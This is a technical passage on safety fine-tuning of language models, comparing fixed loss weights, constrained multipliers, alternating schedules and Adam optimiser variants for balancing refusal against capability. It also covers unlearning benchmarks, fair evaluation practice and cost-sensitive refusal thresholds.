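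## Whether fixed weights can reach every useful trade-off

A search over fixed weights can succeed only if some weight leads to the model the developer wants. Such a weight always exists when both losses are convex. Without convexity, a model can lie on the trade-off curve without minimising any weighted sum of the losses.

### Why a weighted sum misses some models

Suppose a developer can choose among three models. Model A has a suppression loss of 0 and a capability loss of 1, model B has 1 and 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. No model beats another on both losses, so all three lie on the trade-off curve. With a weight of w on suppression and 1 − w on capability, the weighted sum is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so C never has the lowest sum. If C's losses were 0.4, it would have the lowest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

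On a chart with one loss on each axis, models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum means moving this line as close to the origin as possible while it still touches an attainable point. The line can touch the curve where it bulges towards the origin, but not inside a dent. The points it can reach lie on the curve's convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight along the curve's lower-left side. Model C is in a dent because the string from A to B passes below it, through (0.5, 0.5).

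### An example in which every weight fails

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the whole curve is one dent. The model has a single parameter x between 0 and π/2. If cos x stands for the capability loss and sin x for the suppression loss, with a limit of 0.6, the problem is to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6

As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest permitted x, about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

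A fixed penalty weight c would instead minimise cos x + c·sin x. This sum rises and then falls over the interval, so its minimum is always at one end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the suppression loss of 1 exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the suppression loss is zero but the capability loss is at its maximum.

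The correct Lagrange multiplier for this limit is 0.75, but it also fails as a fixed weight. With c = 0.75, the sum is 1.25 at the right answer, 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. The slope is zero at the right answer because the sum reaches its maximum there, so gradient descent moves away from that point, going to 0 from x = 0.5 and to π/2 from x = 0.7.

Plain multiplier updates don't settle at the answer either, because the sum is an arch for every value of the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end. The damping term from their proportional-integral controller fixes this by changing the weight on suppression to λ + κ(sin x − 0.6), which rises as soon as x moves too far right and falls when it moves too far left. For small steps, a κ above about 2 turns the top of the arch into the bottom of a valley. Ramirez and colleagues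 used 12, and x settled at 0.644 with λ at 0.75.

### What the other schedules aim for

Choosing the objective at random before each step gives the same average step as a weighted sum, so it misses the same models. In the cosine example, the noise might move x across the top of the arch, but x would not stay there.

Several other methods can reach the missed point:

- A long suppression stage that starts near π/2 passes through the right answer on its way to 0, so a developer could stop it when the suppression loss reaches 0.6.
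- A penalty on violations only, like the one Pandit and colleagues use, has its minimum at the right answer for any weight above 2.
- Two-sided gradient projection finds the right answer only if it starts there, because it stays wherever it starts, as in the earlier one-parameter example.

MAXRIGHT minimises the larger of the two weighted gaps by training whichever is larger at the time. In the three-model example with equal weights, it picks C, whose larger loss is 0.6, over A and B, whose larger losses are both 1. In the cosine example, both losses have a best value of 0. With weights of 3 on capability and 4 on suppression, the weighted gaps are equal at x ≈ 0.64. Below that point the weighted capability gap is larger, so training raises x. Above it the weighted suppression gap is larger, so training lowers x. The method needs no damping, but the developer has to find the 3 to 4 ratio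 and can't work it out from the limit of 0.6 alone.

This target is called the weighted Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) objective. The evidence for it comes from other fields. In reinforcement learning, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared it with weighted sums, using 11 weight settings. The weighted sums had trouble finding solutions in the dented parts of the curve, while the Chebyshev version found several of them but not the whole curve. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version was the most robust on strongly dented curves, although it needs an estimate of the best achievable value of each objective. The advantage disappears when the objectives conflict little. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around AI agents, found that by the last generation of one test a single design was best on both objectives.

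### Choosing between two models at random

A developer can also fill a dent in the trade-off curve by keeping two models and picking one at random for each request. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected losses are then weighted averages of the two models' losses. In the cosine example, using x = π/2 for 60% of requests and x = 0 for the rest gives an average suppression loss of 0.6 and an average capability loss of 0.4. The best single model within the limit has a capability loss of 0.8, twice the mixture's average.

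But averages are a poor guide to safety here. If one request in ten goes to a permissive model, a user who sends the same harmful request ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that model at least once. Assigning each user permanently to one model would prevent this, but a tenth of users would then always get the permissive one. A developer might reasonably prefer a single model from inside the dent, despite its worse average.

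### When suitable weights must exist

Defenders of fixed weights can reply that dents in the trade-off curve may disappear when a model is described by its output probabilities instead of its parameters. Suppose a model can't tell a certain harmful request from a borderline one and refuses both with probability p. Its suppression loss is −ln p and its capability loss is −ln(1 − p). Two models with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 have an average loss of 1.20 on each objective, but a single model with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each. The single model does better because both losses are convex in p. The curve therefore has no dent, and a weight of w on suppression and 1 − w on capability gives p = w, so every trade-off has its own weight.

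The general form of this argument is strong duality. It holds when

min { L_cap : L_sup ≤ ε } = max over λ ≥ 0 of min { L_cap + λ(L_sup − ε) }

where both minima are over all available models. If the two sides are equal and some λ attains the maximum, the best model within the limit also minimises the weighted sum with that λ held fixed. In the cosine example the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.4, the value that random mixing achieves.

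Strong duality holds if the losses are convex in the output probabilities, the model is flexible enough to produce any mixture of outputs, and at least one model stays strictly within the limit.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this result to choose a fixed weight before training. They maximise a helpfulness score r, minus a KL penalty with weight β, while requiring the safety score g to improve on the original model's by a set margin. Both scores are averages over responses, so they are linear in the output probabilities, and the conditions hold if the model can produce any distribution of responses. For each λ, the best model is

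π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[(r(x, y) + λ·g(x, y))/β]

where π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x. This formula lets them predict how safe each λ would make the model, using only responses from the original.

They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated the weight for each of eight safety margins, and trained a version of Alpaca-7B with each weight held fixed. The measured safety gains closely followed the predictions, which weakens the objection that a weight's effect can't be predicted before training. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated weights were too high, especially for large margins.

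### Where real networks break the assumptions

Convexity depends on the choice of loss. The negative log-probability of a wanted response is convex in the output probabilities, but gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of an unwanted one, which is concave. Entesari and colleagues designed their unlearning loss to be convex in the model's raw scores partly for this reason. The original model always strictly satisfies their limit on the retain loss, provided the limit allows some rise in that loss. They acknowledge that strong duality may still fail for an actual network.

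The flexibility condition is harder to meet. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their outputs, and no network of a given size can produce every mixture exactly. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, calculated how much this can matter. Suppose that for every mixture some network comes within ν of it on average, and that the loss changes at most M times as fast as the output. The two sides of the duality equation then differ by at most

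(1 + μ)·M·ν

where μ is the size of the multiplier in a slightly stricter version of the problem. With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for a multiplier of 1 and 0.51 for a multiplier of 50. The guarantee is therefore weakest for strict limits, which tend to need large multipliers. It also assumes bounded losses, while the negative log-probability has no upper bound.

Chamon and colleagues also prove strong duality for some non-convex losses. A sufficiently flexible model can behave like one model on some inputs and like another on the rest, which removes the need to choose between the two at random. This is exact only if no single input has a positive probability. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the condition fails, although each prompt is usually so rare that the error should be small. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026), which uses the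 same mechanism, adds that strong duality concerns losses over the whole population and does not by itself imply anything about learning from a sample.

Even convex losses don't guarantee that every combination of refusal rates is reachable. For example, if the earlier model that can't tell the two requests apart always gives its most probable response, it refuses both when w is above 0.5 and answers both when w is below 0.5. The measured refusal rates jump between 0% and 100% at w = 0.5, even though the losses change smoothly with w.

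Hu and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can fit every task's training data perfectly, so the trade-off curve shrinks to a single point that any positive weights can reach. A large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred refusals may come close to this. If so, the trade-off the developer sees would arise on requests outside the training data, which these theorems on training losses don't cover.

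### Linear networks with three or more tasks

Hu and colleagues' main theory covers smaller networks, in which tasks have to compete. In their linear networks, k tasks share one layer of q units, and each task has its own output layer. For q = 1 and q = k − 1, they proved that the attainable losses form a union of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. A balanced solution can lie on a crease where two surfaces meet. A weighted sum can't reach that solution if the surfaces slope differently there, because one set of weights would have to match both slopes.

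For q = 1, they showed that, under mild technical assumptions, weighted sums reach every trade-off if and only if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can remove all negative correlations between them. This is always possible with two tasks, so the theory predicts that weighted sums can reach every trade-off between one suppression objective and one capability objective. A developer who adds a separate objective for borderline requests or a second kind of harm has three tasks, and then it may not be possible, for example when every pair is negatively correlated. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, sign flips would work half the time for three tasks, one time in eight for four and one in 64 for five.

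Hu and colleagues checked the theory on robot-arm data with three tasks that fail the test. They trained 100,000 models, weighting the task losses randomly for each, and the results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks. MGDA and a variant each found a balanced solution that the weighted sums had missed.

Hu and colleagues don't dispute Xin and colleagues' experimental finding that tuned weights matched specialised optimisers, but they argue that the accompanying convex theory can't explain it. The translation experiments had only two tasks, which in the linear theory is too few for fixed weights to miss any useful trade-off. Refusal training is further from that theory because it uses non-linear networks and different prompts for each objective.

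### Looking for a gap in refusal training

The evidence from safety training is indirect. The eight models that Huang and colleagues trained show no obvious gap, but the study measured safety and helpfulness scores rather than refusal rates, and eight weights could easily be too few to reveal a small gap. None of Dai and colleagues' seven fixed weights matched their adjustable multiplier, which could be due to a gap or to the wide spacing between the weights.

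In Ramirez and colleagues' classification experiment, the fixed weights all missed the target, more likely because the grid was too coarse than because no fixed weight could reach it. Their adjustable multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights they had tried, and did so without damping, unlike in the cosine example. A fixed weight of 1.83 would therefore probably have worked too.

A developer could look for a gap by training with nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9, using several random seeds for each, and plotting both losses on held-out requests. They could then add weights between the two neighbours whose results are furthest apart. Without a gap, the results get closer together as the weights do, but at a gap the jump stays about the same size, as it does between c = 0.99 and c = 1.01 in the cosine example. Runs near a gap with the same weight but different seeds may also fall into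 two groups.

To find out whether any useful model lies between the two groups, the developer would then need to train with a damped multiplier and a limit inside the jump. Suppose this produces a model that neither group beats on both losses. If it lies on the far side of the straight line between the groups, as seen from the origin, it is in a dent that fixed weights can't reach. If it lies on the near side, it has a lower weighted sum than either group for some choice of weights. In that case, the fixed-weight runs missed it because they were poorly trained, and a better learning rate or longer training might find it.

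## Whether the gains come from the schedule or from tuning and the optimiser

A poor learning rate can prevent training with a fixed weight from finding models it could otherwise reach, and can make one schedule look better than another. The optimiser can have the same effect. Most developers train language models with Adam or the closely related AdamW, and under Adam, blending and alternation differ even when the learning rate is tiny.

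### How Adam combines two objectives

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. One, m, averages recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. Apart from small corrections, each step changes the parameter by

−η · m / √v

Dividing by √v largely removes the effect of the gradient's size, so a parameter moves by η per step whether its gradient is a steady 10 or a steady 1.

Suppose a parameter has a steady gradient of +10 on the suppression objective and −1 on the capability objective, so lowering the parameter helps suppression and harms capability. The table shows the result when both averages cover many steps.

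| Training | m | v | Change over two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 9 | 81 | −2η |
| Alternation, shared averages | 4.5 | 50.5 | −1.27η |
| Alternation, separate averages | 10 and −1 | 100 and 1 | 0 |

With shared averages, even the capability step lowers the parameter, because m is still positive after a single gradient of −1. With separate averages, the suppression step lowers it by η and the capability step raises it by η. Under plain gradient descent, one step on each objective would have the same effect as one step on the sum, so the differences in the table come from Adam.

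Two updates on the sum also use twice as much data as two alternating updates. With one batch from each objective, the sum allows only one update, which moves the parameter by −η. Alternation with shared averages moves it further.

Separate averages also make the loss weights irrelevant. Multiplying the suppression loss by 5 raises both m and √v from 10 to 50, so the step is still η. In a blended run, reducing the suppression weight from 1 to 0.05 would reverse the parameter's direction. A developer who uses separate averages has to balance the objectives through step counts and learning rates. For example, taking five capability steps for every suppression step would raise the parameter by 4η per cycle.

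In *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning*, Jean, Firat and Johnson (2019) noticed this problem in translation models. They gave each language pair its own averages and adjusted the learning rates instead of the gradients.

Noise also affects the balance. If the suppression gradient still averages 10 but has a standard deviation of 30, √v rises to about 32 and the average step shrinks to 0.32η. Separate averages therefore give larger steps, on average, to the objective with more consistent gradients. That could be suppression, since refusals are more alike than ordinary answers.

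### Earlier work on separate averages

Researchers tested separate averages in multi-task learning before they were used in unlearning. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (Pascal, Michiardi and colleagues, 2021) compared a summed loss, alternation with shared averages and alternation with separate averages, tuning the learning rate for each. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, the network labelled objects and estimated depth and surface orientation. Its labelling score was 24.3 with the summed loss, 24.9 with shared averages and 29.5 with separate averages. On Cityscapes, where the tasks were seven similar kinds of labelling, the scores were 69.8, 69.7 and 69.5, in the same order.

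Both alternating methods made three updates on NYUv2 for each update of the summed loss. Extra updates can't explain the gain from separate averages, because alternation with shared averages made just as many updates and gained little. But all the losses had a weight of one, so tuning the weights might have achieved some of the same rebalancing. The lack of a gain on Cityscapes fits this explanation, because its losses are similar and need less rebalancing.

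*AdaTask* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared separate averages for each task with tuned loss weights. The method computes every task's gradient at each step, scales each with its own averages and adds the results, so it doesn't alternate between tasks. On Cityscapes, with depth estimation and labelling, it improved on equal weights by an average of 9.3%, compared with 5.7% for weights from a grid search. It also beat the searched weights on all four measures. Separate averages can do more than a loss weight because they rescale the gradient individually for each parameter, while a loss weight scales a task's whole gradient by one factor.

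The results were less favourable in their artificial test, in which one task had much larger gradients. The error on the weaker task fell from 0.217 to 0.070, but the error on the dominant task rose from 0.011 to 0.042, so separate averages mainly shifted the balance towards the weaker task.

Jean and colleagues used separate averages throughout, so their results show what a changing schedule adds. They trained on 1 million English–German sentence pairs and almost 40 million English–French ones. A fixed schedule with 75% French scored 26.2 on German and 41.0 on French. A schedule that gave more training to whichever language was further behind scored 26.4 and 40.7. They concluded that searching over fixed schedules gave slightly better results than adapting them during training.

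### DualOptim

In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) applied separate averages to machine unlearning. They found that an image classifier's gradients were much larger and more variable on the forget set than on the retain set, so they used Adam for forgetting and kept the original training optimiser for retaining. For this classifier, that was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which accumulates past gradients but doesn't divide by their size.

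They proved that the upper bound on the variance of the parameters is no higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum. The theorem applies to SGD and assumes smooth losses, bounded noise and almost no correlation between forget and retain gradients. Part of the reason for the result is that separate momentum applies an old forget gradient again only at later forget steps, while shared momentum does so at every later step. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the total weight applied to each gradient eventually reaches ten times its original size under both methods. After ten pairs of forget and retain steps, it has reached about 8.8 times with shared momentum and 6.5 times with separate momentum. The theorem compares upper bounds, not actual variances, and a lower learning rate would reduce both bounds.

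Zhong, Luo and Liu tested the choice of optimiser separately from the choice of averages. They used SFRon, an unlearning method that already alternates, to make a classifier forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The gap in the table is the average difference from a retrained model on four measures, in percentage points. The variation is the average standard deviation across five forget sets.

| Optimiser | Gap | Variation |
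|---|---|---|
| SGD, shared | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| SGD, separate | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Adam, shared | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Adam, separate | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for retaining | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Separating SGD's momentum made the results only slightly more stable. Switching from SGD to a shared Adam nearly halved the variation, and separating Adam's averages halved it again. All five versions alternate, so the greater stability comes entirely from the optimiser.

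### DualOptim+

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DualOptim+* that keeping separate averages for the forget and retain gradients brought only marginal gains in language models. In a small language model, the two averages were nearly at right angles. The cosine between the forget and retain gradients, smoothed over recent steps, also fluctuated widely, so the objectives didn't oppose each other consistently.

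Two gradients can be orthogonal overall and still conflict on individual parameters. For example, (10, 1) and (−1, 10) have an inner product of zero, but they have opposite signs on the first parameter and the same sign on the second. Adam scales each parameter separately, so the update to the first parameter would be very different depending on whether the two objectives share running averages or keep separate ones.

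DualOptim+ keeps a base average of all gradients, plus an average for each objective of how its gradients differ from the base. Each step uses the base plus the current objective's difference, and squared gradients are handled the same way. In the example with gradients of +10 and −1, the base settles at 4.5 and the differences at 5.5 and −5.5. Adding each difference to the base gives 10 and −1, the same values as separate averages. Any advantage over separate averages must therefore come when gradients change or fluctuate, since the base updates on every batch.

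Zhong, Li and colleagues compared four methods on TOFU, the test with invented authors. The table shows results for training the model to forget 5% of the data by saying that it doesn't know. Each cell gives a forgetting score, which rewards both avoiding the true answer and giving a proper refusal, then a score for retained ability. The last column uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

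| Method | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 65.4 / 36.3 | 74.4 / 55.6 | 69.4 / 68.8 |
| Alternation, shared averages | 66.0 / 47.8 | 73.0 / 73.9 | 65.6 / 70.5 |
| Alternation, separate averages | 66.4 / 49.5 | 73.4 / 73.6 | 69.2 / 70.6 |
| DualOptim+ | 67.6 / 51.5 | 72.7 / 75.9 | 69.4 / 73.1 |

When all the parameters were trainable, switching from the sum to alternation preserved 12 to 18 points more ability, far more than any change to the averages did. Alternation may not explain all of this gain, because the methods also differed in how much they trained on the forget set. The alternating runs took five retain steps for every forget step, so about 50 of their 300 steps used the forget set, compared with all 300 in the blended run.

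Zhong, Li and colleagues partly tested whether tuning explains the gains by tuning the blended run on Phi-1.5. Reducing the forget weight from 1 to 0.1 raised retained ability from 36.9 to 42.8, which was still below the alternating run's score. It also lowered the forgetting score from 70.6 to 63.7. They tried five learning rates as well, but they varied the weight and the learning rate separately and didn't report shorter runs.

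A closer comparison uses one retain step per forget step. With that ratio, alternation with shared averages scored 55.8 overall (the mean of forgetting and retained ability), while the best blended run scored 53.8. This two-point lead is weak evidence, because the default blended settings scored 53.8 in the tuning experiment but 50.9 in the main results.

With LoRA, the advantage of alternation mostly disappeared. Blending had a higher overall score than alternation with shared averages in four of six tests, but DualOptim+ beat blending in all six, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. LoRA limits how the model can change, which may have kept the blended runs from damaging it so badly.

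The choice of loss also mattered. In another experiment, where Llama-3-8B was trained to forget 20 real people, the refusal loss reduced retained ability from 61.5 to between 27.4 and 29.2 under all four methods. A version of DualOptim+ that differs only in storing its averages less precisely scored 33.4, so differences of a few points may be noise. With a loss that makes the model's predictions more uniform, retained ability was 24.5 for the sum, 35.2 for alternation, 37.5 with separate averages and 48.4 with DualOptim+.

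### The same comparison in refusal training

Zhong, Li and colleagues also ran a refusal experiment in which every method used the same ratio of ordinary to safety data. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that had lost much of its safety in fine-tuning, and trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples. The blended run mixed the examples at random, while the alternating runs took ten ordinary steps for every safety step.

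| Method | Safe responses, % | General ability | Over-refusal on XSTest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 30.6 | 0.4 |
| Blended | 96.5 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| Alternation, shared averages | 97.9 | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Alternation, separate averages | 97.6 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| DualOptim+ | 97.4 | 32.2 | 28.1 |

(The paper gives DualOptim+ an average ability of 32.8, but its five test scores average 32.2.)

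All four methods made the model much safer but also made it refuse more than a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts. With 250 prompts, the sampling error of each over-refusal rate is nearly three percentage points, which is larger than the range across the methods. In these data, the schedule and the averages made little difference to refusal.

Separate averages also need more memory. Adam normally stores two numbers per parameter. Separate averages double this and DualOptim+ triples it, although storing the numbers at lower precision avoids most of the increase. Choi and colleagues also kept separate states in SAUL, so the optimiser could contribute to its results too.

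### What tuning can do without a second objective

If ordinary settings are poor, almost any change to training may look like an improvement. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety a developer can keep by changing only the optimisation settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, without any suppression objective. With common settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful prompts. Tuning the batch size, learning rate, gradient accumulation (the number of batches per update) and number of epochs reduced this to 4.6% and raised the model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

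Mixing in safety examples under the original settings gave almost the same unsafe rate, 4.8%, and an MT-Bench score of 4.30. If a carefully tuned new schedule beats an untuned baseline, the gain could therefore come from tuning alone.

Kim and colleagues think that large, noisy steps push the model out of a narrow region of parameters where it stays safe. When they added random noise to the parameters, safety deteriorated well before general ability did. Models that moved further from their starting point also tended to be less safe. This agrees with the results from Lisa, where limiting how far the model moved provided much of the protection.

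They also tested two ways of controlling the updates. A-GEM uses a set of safety examples and one-sided projection to protect safety. Parameter averaging keeps a running average of the model's parameters and uses no safety data. The next table has columns for harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of elaborate requests. The d′ values are calculated from those two columns, with a low score on harmless prompts counted as over-refusal.

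| Method | Harmful prompts, AdvBench, % unsafe | Harmful prompts, WildJailbreak, % unsafe | Harmless prompts, WildJailbreak, % answered well | d′ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 | 0.67 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 | 0.70 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 0.61 |
| Parameter averaging | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 1.17 |

On WildJailbreak, tuning and projection made the model more cautious without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Parameter averaging did improve this ability. The reason is less clear, because the published formula gives the newest parameters most of the weight, which would hardly smooth them, though the code may work differently.

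Tuning was also not enough for some models. It reduced the unsafe rate on AdvBench from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3-3B, but A-GEM reached 2.5% and 4.6%. The training data also mattered, since fine-tuning Llama on ORCA, another harmless dataset, produced almost no unsafe answers even before tuning.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Testing a method at a single setting shows only one point on its trade-off curve. In *Selective Generalization*, a study of unwanted generalisation rather than refusal, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and varied the settings where they could. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, while using about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep it well behaved on other subjects.

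Mixing the good examples into the training data didn't help. Giving them more weight helped, but made the model worse at the medical task. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the good examples and from DPO with pairs of good and bad responses. These results varied little between runs. Both methods add a second loss to the main one, so the experiment suggests that the form of the loss can matter more than whether training blends or alternates objectives.

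In the other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on mathematics conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with wrong answers. Gradient projection did best on the chart and the KL penalty also looked promising, but the confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method. Projection had only one point on the chart because it had no obvious setting to vary. Neither experiment included an alternating schedule.

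### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing methods under the same settings can be unfair. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in unlearning for models that handle images and text, different shared settings led to opposite conclusions about which of two methods was better. After a separate search for each method's settings, gradient difference, a simple sum of a retain loss and a negated forget loss, achieved the best overall balance.

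The methods being compared should therefore get equal tuning budgets, counting any tuning that went into designing a new method. Entrants in an unlearning competition had developed their methods against the final score, so the organisers tuned older methods on that score as well (*Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024). The same concern applies to the small lead that Fernando and colleagues found for ALRIGHT over mixing.

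Researchers should also choose checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by the same rule for every method, because the rule can change which method ranks first. *ShadowBench* (2026) tries five learning rates with up to three checkpoints each. It first requires a checkpoint to stop naming the forgotten subject, then rejects any that has collapsed. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) instead uses the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score. For example, scores of 90 and 40 have a higher ordinary mean than 65 and 60, but a lower harmonic mean.

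In unlearning, developers may tune on the forget set, because that is the material they want to remove. In refusal training, they need one set of harmful and borderline requests for tuning and another for the final test, because the model has to handle requests it has never seen.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) compares models at different points on the trade-off curve by merging each unlearned model with the original until all the models retain the same ability, then measuring how much they have forgotten. For refusal, the equivalent would be to compare harmful compliance at the same over-refusal rate. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several test sets and judges, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that changing either could change the conclusions about fine-tuning.

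Data and computing time need to match too. Suppose each blended step uses 20 suppression examples and 20 capability examples. If each alternating step uses 40 examples of one kind, both methods use the same data in the same number of updates. Each alternating gradient then averages twice as many examples of its kind, but the model goes longer between updates for each objective.

Researchers could separate the effect of the schedule from that of the optimiser by training four versions: blended and alternating, each with shared and separate optimiser averages. *AdaTask* shows that the blended version with separate averages is possible, although it needs a separate gradient for each objective. Each version should have its own search over learning rates and over the balance between the objectives. With separate averages, that balance should be varied through step counts or learning rates, because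 changing the loss weights would have no effect. If alternation beat blending with both kinds of averages, the gain would come from the schedule, but if the gain appeared only when the averages changed, it would come from the optimiser.

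## How each schedule moves the refusal threshold in a simple model

A model simple enough to work out by hand can illustrate how each training method might move the line between refused and answered requests, but it is not evidence about how real language models behave.

### One threshold for every group

Suppose a model sorts requests into groups and can't tell the requests within a group apart. A share p of each group is harmful, and the model refuses a fraction q of the group. It is flexible enough to choose q separately for each group. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the wanted response, and a harmful request counts ρ times as much as a permitted one. The average loss in a group is

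−ρp·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at

q = ρp / (ρp + 1 − p)

The model therefore refuses most of a group when p > 1/(1 + ρ). This threshold is 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0.25 for ρ = 3. A model that always gives its most probable response would refuse every group above the threshold and answer every group below it.

The same formula is standard in classification with unequal costs. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a bank can be right to refuse a card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should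 refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. Similarly, a developer might want a much lower threshold for questions about bioweapons than for those about picking locks, which would require a separate ρ for each kind of harm.

Suppose there are three groups, making up 10%, 20% and 70% of requests, and that 90%, 30% and 5% of the requests in them, respectively, are harmful. The table shows how often the model refuses if it samples its responses. As before, d′ measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from permitted requests, and c measures its reluctance to refuse.

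| ρ | Refused in each group, % | Harmful refused, % | Permitted refused, % | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 30 / 5 | 54 | 10 | 1.37 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 96 / 56 / 14 | 68 | 22 | 1.23 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99 / 81 / 34 | 81 | 43 | 1.04 | −0.35 |

Raising ρ multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor in every group, so the order of the groups never changes. The refusal rate changes most in the middle group, which contains most of the doubtful cases. d′ falls even though the model is no worse at telling requests apart, because d′ assumes that refusal scores follow two bell curves, and these scores take only three values.

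Elkan also proved that a developer can move the threshold by changing the number of examples instead of their weights. Keeping one in three permitted examples has the same effect as setting ρ to 3. Equal weights therefore also move the threshold if the developer averages the suppression and capability losses separately. If 1% of real requests are harmful and both training sets are representative of their kind, equal weights amount to ρ = 99. The model would then refuse most of any group in which more than 1% of requests are harmful.

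### When the model can tell the requests apart

The threshold matters only for groups that mix harmful and permitted requests. If the model can separate the two completely, it can lower both losses towards zero, and their weights have much less influence on the final model.

Byrd and Lipton tested this on image classification and paraphrase detection in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). In one experiment, they trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random seeds agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority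 votes over nine seeds, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

A small example shows why the effect fades. Let the refusal score be b + wx, where x is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a permitted one, and let the model refuse when the score is positive. With ρ = 3, gradient descent brings b close to ½·ln 3, or 0.55, but w keeps growing because a steeper score always lowers the loss. As w grows, the boundary at x = −b/w moves towards the midpoint, from −0.11 when w is 5 to −0.055 when w is 10. Equal weights would also put the boundary at the midpoint. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses this effect formally.

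The weights keep more influence if something stops w from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the weights' influence. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to detect paraphrases, the results for the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Refusal training is often similarly short, so its weights probably still matter when developers stop.

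Two of their other results limit how far the threshold formula applies. They gave 5% of the cat and dog images the wrong label, so that no rule could classify every image correctly, but the weights still had little lasting effect because the network memorised those images. A language model trained for many epochs on a few hundred requests could also memorise which look-alikes to refuse. Removing examples of one class did shift the predictions, and reweighting the loss didn't correct the shift. In such networks, unlike in Elkan's theorem, changing the data is not equivalent to changing the weights.

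### A limit on harmful answers

Suppose the developer replaces the weight with a constraint. The model may give harmful answers to at most 5% of all requests, and within that limit it should refuse as few permitted requests as possible.

Harmful requests in the three groups make up 9%, 6% and 3.5% of all requests. Refusing the first group prevents the most harmful answers for each permitted request refused, and it leaves harmful answers at 9.5% of all requests. The model must then remove another 4.5 points, and the best way to do so is to refuse 75% of the middle group. In total it refuses 14% of permitted requests.

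If the mix changes to 20%, 10% and 70%, harmful requests in the three groups make up 18%, 3% and 3.5% of all requests. Refusing the whole first group now leaves 6.5%, so the model needs to refuse only 50% of the middle group. The refusal rate for that group has changed, although the share of harmful requests in it is still 0.3. With a fixed ρ, the rate would be the same in both mixes.

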